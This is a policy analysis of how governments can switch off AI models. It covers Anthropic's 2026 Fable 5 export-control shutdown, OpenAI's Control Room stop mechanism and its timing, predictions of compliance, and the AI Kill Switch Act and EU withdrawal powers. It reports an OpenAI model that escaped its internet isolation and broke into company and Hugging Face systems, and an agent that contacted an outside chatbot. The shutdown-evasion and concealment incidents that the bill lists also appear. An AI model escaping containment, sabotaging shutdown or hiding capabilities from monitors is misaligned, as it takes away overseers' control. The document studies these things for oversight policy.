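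Anthropic disabled more than the letter required, but officials had also asked it that afternoon to take the models down altogether. The shutdown could have been a protest, since cutting off everyone put more pressure on the government than cutting off only foreigners, and Anthropic criticised the order in the same statement that announced it. But there is no sign that the company had a lawful narrower option ready and chose not to use it.

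### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's version in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly issued the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

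Anonymous sources supported Sacks's account. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's first response as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue." A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof."

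People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. In their account, officials first asked for Amodei around noon, reached him by phone within 75 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Officials said they had been told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false." Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic said in its statement that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

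Both sides accept that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that Anthropic left the model on. They dispute whether Amodei also refused to repair the safeguards, and no recording or transcript is public. He may have refused to withdraw the model within 90 minutes but been willing to discuss a fix, and an official who wanted action that afternoon could easily have heard this as a refusal of both.

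The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic's view of the risk. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

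But Anthropic chose Moussouris and ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). A source told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with it during the discussions. If that suspicion did influence the order, Amodei's argument did not address one of the government's reasons for it.

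Refusing the request was lawful because no order existed yet. Anthropic may have misjudged the risk, but that would not be disobedience. Once the letter arrived, the company did most of what a firm acting in good faith would do. It closed the service the same evening, publicly disagreed with the order, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate. Willison's log broadly supports Anthropic's public account. The company's internal messages, the kind of evidence that exposed Apple, have not become public.

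Obeying was also in Anthropic's interest. Herrera and Nolan put the company's valuation at $965 billion, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. A criminal case over export violations would have put that sale at risk. Anthropic is an American company, and most of its executives' and investors' assets that a prosecutor would care about are in the United States, so it lacked the protection that Clearview had from being far from its regulators.

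Anthropic argued when officials made their request at 1 pm on 12 June, but complied after Lutnick issued an order at 5:21 pm. Hosts in Germany behaved similarly in October 2023, when they ignored police referrals about Hamas propaganda and then obeyed orders about the same material. The comparison is imperfect because the letter to Anthropic covered only foreigners, but the company seems unlikely to have switched off its best model that night without a legal threat.

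A smaller request had gone differently. Some weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to end a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos because they suspected the company of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. The source told Axios that officials had not threatened export controls, but the White House says it had. Losing one customer cost Anthropic far less than withdrawing Fable 5 from all of them.

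### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks soon stalled. Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that nobody yet knew how access would resume, so the websites that date the models' return to that day are wrong. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick in the days before the first agreement, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

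On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time." Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, came back first because the government could choose who used it.

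Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he told Anthropic in a letter that day that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and most users had been without the model for slightly longer.

Fable 5 returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report and says it stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong,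 which makes it less clear why the old ones had justified an emergency order.

Sacks can cite the classifier as evidence that the problem was fixable all along, and that Anthropic fixed it once it had to. Anthropic can say that the fix took much longer than 90 minutes and made the product somewhat worse for legitimate users, all to block something that other models would do anyway.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks day and night. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale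 would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years. But it made them just after officials had shown they could shut down its main product in an evening. At the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler said AI developers had learned that his agency could restrict a model if they didn't cooperate before releasing it.

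## Whether the evidence carries over to AI models

Anthropic's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is a single case, and most of the other evidence about obedience concerns posts, apps and websites. Using that evidence to predict the next AI shutdown requires an argument with four premises:

1. A developer controls nearly every route to a hosted model, so it can stop the model quickly.
2. Large firms within a government's reach obey when they expect to be punished for refusing.
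3. A shutdown becomes less complete as more parties hold or run copies of the model.
4. Customers who depend on a model create pressure for exemptions and delay.

The first two are reasons to expect that a government could get a hosted model switched off. The other two limit how soon a shutdown would happen and how much it would achieve. The argument depends most on the claim that large firms obey such orders, and that claim has the least relevant evidence behind it.

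### How fast a developer can stop a model

A hosted model's servers check that an account has permission to use the model before they answer a request. If the developer withdraws that permission, the servers reject the account's requests, whichever app they come from.

A mistake at OpenAI in 2024 showed how much a hosted service can depend on a few shared controls. On 11 December, staff rolled out new software for monitoring the company's hundreds of server clusters. According to OpenAI, all its products began to fail at 3:16 pm Pacific time, including ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the interface that other companies build on. The last did not fully recover until 7:38 pm. A firm ordered to disable one model would want to keep its other models running, which takes more care than accidentally disrupting everything at once.

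OpenAI has since built a switch that can stop individual jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run.
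3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the server refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because servers briefly reuse the result of a recent permission check instead of checking every request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers, so sabotaging the switch would stop the model.

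Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, such as training runs and tests, so 35 seconds is not an estimate of how long the company would take to cut off its customers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its customer services run on a more centralised system and that it can already take them offline, but it has not said how long that would take. The claim is plausible, since the company has to be able to withdraw a faulty product.

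The 35 seconds also start only after somebody decides to stop the job, and deciding can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to review the alert three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The whole episode lasted up to 168 minutes, and 35 seconds is about a third of one percent of that. An OpenAI rule should shorten the review by requiring staff to halt a flagged process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

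A firm that receives a government order doesn't have to detect anything, but its lawyers and executives still have to work out what the order covers. That probably explains much of the four and a half hours Anthropic took in June.

A more fundamental objection is that a capable model might not stay where its developer put it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone cannot contain its most capable models, and now monitors nearly all use of them. To run permanently on another company's computers, a model would also need a copy of its weights and a lot of expensive hardware. If it managed that, it would still be running after the developer closed every official route to it.

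That remains a remote possibility for the models firms sell today, and it isn't a good reason to doubt the premise. A large developer could probably cut off its own customers within minutes of deciding to, but a shutdown is likely to take hours because the developer also has to make the decision and call its cloud partners.

### Whether firms would obey when the model is the business

European hosts carry out nearly all the removal orders they receive, but a host loses almost nothing by deleting a video, whereas a flagship model may bring in most of a developer's income. If a model earns $20 million a day and the developer is certain to be fined $1 million for each day it leaves the model on, it still gains $19 million a day by disobeying. That changes only if it also expects to lose something else, such as its government contracts or its executives' freedom. A government that based its penalties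 for AI developers on how hosts respond to fines would set them far too low.

Orders that affect a whole service are a better comparison, but there are few of them. Egypt's internet providers, OpenAI in Italy, TikTok's American suppliers and Anthropic were all within reach of the government that gave the order, and all shut off service by the deadline or within about a day and a half. TikTok's hosts resumed service as soon as the threat of punishment eased. Clearview AI and DeepSeek, which were outside the government's reach, kept operating.

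Four out of four sounds convincing. But even if these were a random sample, the true rate of obedience could be as low as 47%, because firms that obeyed 47% of the time would still produce four out of four about one time in twenty:

0.47⁴ ≈ 5%.

The cases are also far from a random sample. The Egyptian government could have cut the providers off itself, and Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market. Anthropic kept selling its other models and expected a settlement within days. X, by contrast, held out for weeks against orders in Brazil despite its large business there, though those orders concerned particular accounts, not the whole platform.

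No government is known to have ordered a leading AI developer to switch off everything it sells, or to keep its main model off permanently. A developer facing such an order would probably go to court before it openly refused. Anthropic has already shown it will sue the American government when it has time. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" (court's opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using its products in defence work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

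The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the wider campaign against the company but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The dispute may continue, since 17 former officials have backed a request for the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

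In June, by contrast, Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. It probably acted differently because of how much time it had and how long it expected the restrictions to last. An order with no end date would give any developer a strong reason to ask a judge to suspend it. If the judge agreed, the model would stay on for months even though the developer had not disobeyed. The evidence on takedowns is of little use here, because FRA found no host that had challenged a removal order in court.

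A developer could also follow the wording of an order but defeat its purpose. If an order names one model, the developer could train that model slightly further and release it under a new name. It could also keep the original model running in a product with a different name, and customers would find it hard to tell which model was answering. No developer is publicly known to have done either in response to an order, but Apple's conduct over its App Store commission suggests that firms are more tempted to evade orders when more income is at stake.

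A large domestic firm that receives a temporary order backed by criminal penalties will still most likely obey quickly. If a permanent order targets a firm's main product, the record supports little more than a guess that the firm would sue first and obey if it lost.

### Copies in other hands

The developer can close its own app and programming interface without anyone's help. It needs its cloud partners to cut off access through their platforms, and in June Amazon, Google and Microsoft all appear to have done so. Models installed on a customer's own systems are harder to disable, because some customers run them inside closed networks, where the developer may have no live connection to its software. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control other people's copies, even if it later withdraws the model, as happened with models such as WizardLM-2.

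Suppose the developer's own products handle 60% of a model's use, three cloud providers handle 30%, and customers' installations handle 10%. If the developer and the cloud providers cut everyone off but half of the use on customers' installations continues, completeness is 95%. The remaining 5% could matter more than the rest if it includes the uses that worried the government.

But the number of parties is only a rough guide to how reliably an order will be carried out. Three American cloud companies with contracts and a lot to lose are easier to deal with than one foreign developer that doesn't respond to the government. It also matters whether each party has to act. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model stopped working in products such as Notion without any action by their makers, because every request still went to servers that rejected it. A developer can therefore shut off a model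 however many resellers offer it.

A ban on customers using a model works much less well, because each customer has to find the model and remove it. The Pentagon's contractors had this problem with Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know which of its programs rely on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to search all their systems and report the results through an online form. The Pentagon's count of remaining uses therefore depended on accurate reports from contractors, many of whom could not easily tell where they were using Claude.

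Stopping internal use of a model requires only one company to act, but it may be the hardest kind of shutdown to confirm as complete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) distinguishes between research, use by staff and use by the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI moves a new model from research to staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. A developer that had to stop such a model would need to find every tool and automated process that called on it. A central record of jobs, like the one in Control Room, would help a great deal. Outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own account of the result, as they have with Anthropic's foreign employees.

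Shutdowns tend to be less complete as copies of a model spread, but who holds the copies matters more than how many there are. Completeness drops most when the weights leave the servers of firms that a government can order to act.

### What happened when the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude

The June shutdown was a poor test of whether customers' dependence causes delay, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few customers could have built anything important on it, and those who had could switch to an older Claude model. The Pentagon had been using Claude for much longer. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system able to run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Claude was also part of Maven, a platform run for the military by the software company Palantir,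 which analysts use to sort intelligence.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to do so, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. The Pentagon was calling Claude a threat to national security, but two sources told CBS News that the military used it in its strikes on Iran, which began that same weekend.

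The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo on 6 March giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second memo, dated 2 April, was almost identical but restarted the 180 days. On 11 September the department was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, carried by Prensa Libre, 2026).

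Claude was therefore in use for up to 220 days after the announcement. How late that was depends on the deadline:

| Instruction | Deadline it set | Days late, if use ended on 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of 27 February | 27 August | 39 |
| Memo of 6 March | 2 September | 33 |
| Memo of 2 April | 29 September | 6 |

Use may have ended some days before the BBC's report, so these are maximums, and the Pentagon may have met the last deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) puts the delay at about two months after the end of August, but that doesn't fit a report published on 5 October.

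Officials added 33 of the 39 days by setting later deadlines, and the Pentagon missed the final deadline by at most six days. Comparing the exit date only with the last memo would therefore make the Pentagon look almost on time.

Dependence on Claude explains some of this. 정 attributes the delay to Claude being built into several systems. Air Force Times (2026) reported that in March some military users were stalling, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One IT contractor said the department's technical staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." Officials anticipated such problems. The March memo allowed exemptions beyond the six months, though it also told officials to start with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt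 Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes but that retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer, so the software was apparently not the main obstacle.

But ordinary bureaucracy also took a lot of time. The Air Force issued its own version of the April memo on 21 May, 49 days later, though the document was less than a page long. The lawsuits gave users another reason to wait, since a win for Anthropic might have forced the department to undo the work. The available reporting doesn't show how many of the 220 days each cause accounts for.

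The comparison with a shutdown order is also imperfect, because the Pentagon was telling its own staff and contractors to stop using a product. Anthropic had received no order to switch anything off. The government could have tried to remove Claude from the military within a day by ordering Anthropic to cut it off. Instead, officials gave themselves six months because they knew they needed the model.

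This suggests that customers' dependence affects the government more than the developer. A developer can obey an immediate order in an evening, however many customers complain. Complaints are more likely to influence officials, who can set a distant deadline or grant exemptions after the shutdown. In June the pressure came after the shutdown, and approved organisations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later. If customers had relied on Fable 5 for a year instead of three days, officials might never have sent such an abrupt order, or might have reversed it within days. The premise about delay is therefore right, but the delay would not show up in how quickly the developer obeys.

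### Predictions for four cases

The predictions below assume that a binding order names one model and takes effect at once, and that no court suspends it. The percentages are rough judgements, not calculations, of how likely each prediction is to be right.

| Case | Speed | Completeness | Over-removal | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic firm's hosted model | 2 to 24 hours | Over 99% of customers' access | Near zero if the order covers everyone; high if it covers only some users | 80% | Ordinary customers can still use the model 48 hours after the firm receives the order |
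| The same firm's internal use of the model | Up to a day for research jobs; one to two weeks for everything | High, but with some tools or automated jobs missed at first | Low | 45% | An outside check of server logs shows that all internal use ended within 24 hours |
| A hosted model from a foreign firm with no assets or staff in the country | Days for app stores to act; the developer itself may never act | Partial, with the website or another route still open | Low from the developer; higher if internet providers block shared addresses | 65% | The developer blocks the whole country within a week and keeps the block in place for a month |
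| An open-weight model | About a day for the developer's own copy and service | Near 100% for what the developer controls; unknown but low for all copies | Low from the developer; moderate on sharing sites | 90% | A month later, a thorough search of sharing sites and file-sharing networks finds no working copy |

The first prediction relies heavily on Anthropic's conduct in June, when it had a few hours' warning and sold several other models. The prediction would deserve less confidence if the order covered a firm's only important product. The upper limit of 24 hours allows for a firm that receives an order at night or has never rehearsed a shutdown. If officials set a later deadline, as the Pentagon did, the time should be counted from when the order takes effect, because otherwise a firm that switched off on time would appear to have taken six months.

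Over-removal in that case depends mostly on how officials write the order. It cannot happen if the order covers everyone. If the order covers only foreigners, or only one dangerous use, the firm will probably switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did, unless it has already built nationality checks or better filters for dangerous requests.

Confidence is lowest for internal use because hardly anyone outside a developer has seen such a shutdown. The closest example is OpenAI's decision to stop training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after the agent contacted the outside chatbot. This shows that a large developer can suspend important internal work for eleven days, but OpenAI chose to do it in response to its own problem, and the pause did not cover everything its staff did with AI. A government order would also conflict with the firm's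 daily needs. If engineers use the model to write and check code, stopping it could slow every other project, including the work of complying with the order. Over-removal should also be low, because the firm bears the whole loss from each tool it switches off unnecessarily.

A foreign firm with offices or substantial revenue in the country belongs closer to the first row. It would probably geoblock the country within a day or two, as OpenAI did in Italy, and some users would get around the block. The third row covers firms like DeepSeek, which took its app out of Italian stores but left its website open. The government can order app stores and internet providers to block access instead, but they could not stop the model from running abroad. Stopping it would require help from the developer's own country, which might regard the model as a national asset.

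The prediction about open-weight models is the safest because it does not depend on how the developer responds to the order. If many people had already downloaded the weights, nearly the same number of copies would remain in circulation whether the developer obeyed perfectly or stalled for a week. A very large model might be a partial exception because few people own enough hardware to run one. An order to the main cloud companies could remove much of the practical access, even though the files would survive on private disks.

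Anyone with an account and a short script can check the prediction about a domestic firm's customers, as Willison did with a log for Fable 5. Checking the prediction about internal use would require access to the firm's server records.

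## What shutdown laws require in advance

The United States has no law written for switching off an AI model, so officials used an export-control letter against Anthropic in June 2026. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. Their AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

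The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. After that he would have to reintroduce it, but he would have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party takes control of both chambers that month. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost the midterm elections, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

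### What developers would have to build

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only firms that operate an AI system and offer it to others, for example through a programming interface. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, and the firm must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

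Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these firms to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the firm or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the model down.

Large developers can probably do most of this already, since Anthropic cut off all its customers in under five hours. Suspending a pattern of use is harder, but a developer that had rehearsed it could block requests to write malware, for example, without cutting off everyone else. Rehearsing would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because the company didn't know its users' nationalities. Still, the requirement would probably do more to reduce over-removal than to speed up shutdowns.

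The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must *consider* requiring firms to be capable of these measures, and an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary doesn't have to try anything milder before ordering a shutdown. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do," which is stricter than what the bill requires.

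### From the order to the audit

An emergency order would work as follows.

1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary decides that a "covered incident" has taken place and orders the firm to act.
2. As soon as practicable, the firm preserves the model weights and the records of what the model did, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
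3. The Secretary checks this through an audit, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.
4. The firm has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The firm can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

"As soon as practicable" is a loose deadline compared with the one hour that European hosts get to remove a video. Read literally, the phrase applies only to preserving, notifying and confirming, so the order would have to set any deadline for the shutdown itself. Some flexibility makes sense when switching off one system could break others, but a firm that wanted to stall could argue for days about what was practicable. The Secretary could prevent this by including a specific deadline in each order.

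Because the firm must preserve the weights, it can restore the model if the order turns out to be a mistake, and investigators can study what went wrong. The firm could also release a slightly altered version under a new name, because the bill has no wording like "in whole or in part" in the FTC's order to Everalbum. The Secretary could add such wording to an order.

The compulsory audit improves on the FTC's reliance on sworn statements, since firms have often wrongly certified that they deleted data. But the bill sets no deadline for the audit and doesn't require auditors to search for copies that the firm has not mentioned. It would also exempt anything non-public that the firm submits from freedom-of-information requests, like the ones that made the Justice Department's letters about TikTok public. Outsiders might never learn how completely a firm had obeyed.

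An order stays in force while the firm asks the Secretary to reconsider or challenges it in court, unless a judge suspends it. If the order arrives at 9:00 on a Monday and the firm petitions 48 hours later, the Secretary can take until 9:00 the following Monday to reply. A firm whose model earns $20 million a day would lose $140 million in that week, and the bill provides no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

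### When paying the fine is cheaper

The Secretary could fine a firm up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Over a year, the larger fine comes to

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

A firm whose model earns more than $7.3 billion a year would therefore take in more each day than it could owe in fines. According to the deterrence account, such a firm obeys only if it expects to lose something besides the fines.

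| Model's yearly revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $30 billion | $82 million | 24% |

The fines are overwhelming for the smallest firms the bill covers and modest for the largest, which are the most likely to run the most dangerous models. The revenue threshold above which a firm gains more by disobeying than it loses in fines depends on its costs and the fine it expects. If running the model takes 40% of its revenue, the firm gains only the other 60% by disobeying, and the threshold rises to about $12.2 billion. If the firm also expects to pay only half the maximum fine, the threshold drops to about $6.1 billion.

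A firm might well expect to pay less than the maximum fine. The Secretary can fine a firm only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider any good-faith effort to comply. The hearing could come long after the emergency, although the potential fine would grow every day until then.

Another clause could cancel the fines altogether. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the firm corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. This grace period is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log. But if a firm's shutdown switch failed during an emergency, the firm could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch and so avoid fines that might have reached $600 million in that time. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

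A lawsuit would give the Secretary more leverage over a very large developer. The bill lets the Attorney General sue even before a violation occurs, and a judge who ordered a shutdown could punish disobedience as contempt, with no $20 million limit. The bill contains no criminal penalties of its own, whereas the June letter to Anthropic threatened them.

### Which incidents and models count

The Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident, which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

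- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

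In the June jailbreak, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, apparently while testing it. The finding would almost certainly not have been a covered incident, because nobody has reported any deaths or damage and Fable 5 was not pursuing a goal of its own. A criminal's use of the same technique to cause $100 million of damage probably would have qualified, but only after the harm was done. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to this episode, but the Secretary could not have used the bill to issue the order that Anthropic received.

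The same press release cites the OpenAI model that escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill may not apply, because the incident began inside a test and OpenAI had not released the model. The Secretary could argue that the test was no longer in a controlled environment once the model was on another company's servers. The lack of a release is harder to answer, because the bill covers systems that a firm offers to others.

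For the same reason, a developer could keep its most capable model for its own staff and stay outside the law. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered firms and systems every year and could perhaps extend them to internal models. The bill does not give the Secretary the same power over the definition of an incident.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the law could not have applied to Fable 5 before January 2027, and most new flagship models would be exempt for months. A court might instead treat all versions of Claude as one technology, but the Secretary should settle this in advance by rule.

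A company that publishes a model's weights may earn too little from the model for the bill to apply. If the bill does apply, the company can't maintain the ability to shut down copies on other people's computers, so requiring that ability could amount to a ban on publishing weights. The Secretary must consider how firms make their weights available, but the bill doesn't say which result to prefer. Lieu argued for urgency by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill suits those models much better than models with published weights.

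### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has a shutdown power over general-purpose AI models. *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows it to "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

A provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93 of the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Although the word "request" suggests that a firm could decline, such a request is therefore much closer to a disabling order than to a referral.

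The European fine grows with the size of the firm, and the American one with the length of the disobedience. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue for any company:

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11.

For a company with $30 billion in annual turnover, the European fine would be $900 million, which the American fines would take 45 days to match. The European fine equals about 11 days of the company's worldwide revenue, but the threat is stronger than that suggests because a withdrawal affects only EU sales. If the EU provides a fifth of the company's revenue, the fine equals about 55 days of EU revenue.

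The Commission can also act before a disaster. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets it order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A jailbreak like the one in June might be enough if it suggested that the provider had neglected a serious risk.

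Fines take longer. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

The European Commission seems unlikely to often use its power to withdraw a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice." Its enforcement unit, the AI Office, may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned budget and staffing looked inadequate for the work.

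### A switch that one senator blocked

In September 2026, Republican senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut down their systems in an emergency. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) quotes Paul as warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. His objection is little evidence of how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote.

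A duty to install a switch would not by itself make firms more obedient. Anthropic evidently could have turned off Fable 5 when officials telephoned on 12 June, but it kept the model on until it received a binding order. Lieu and Moran's bill combines the duty to build a switch with a legal power to order its use, so it is more relevant to obedience than a technical requirement alone.

### The case for a statutory power

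Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that the government will try to stop dangerous models even if Congress doesn't pass a law, and that it should decide how before an emergency. In June, export controls gave officials no defined risk threshold and no tested options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu compares the proposed power to the recalls that regulators already order for contaminated food and defective cars. His office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the poll asked a general question about safety and didn't measure support for the bill's details.

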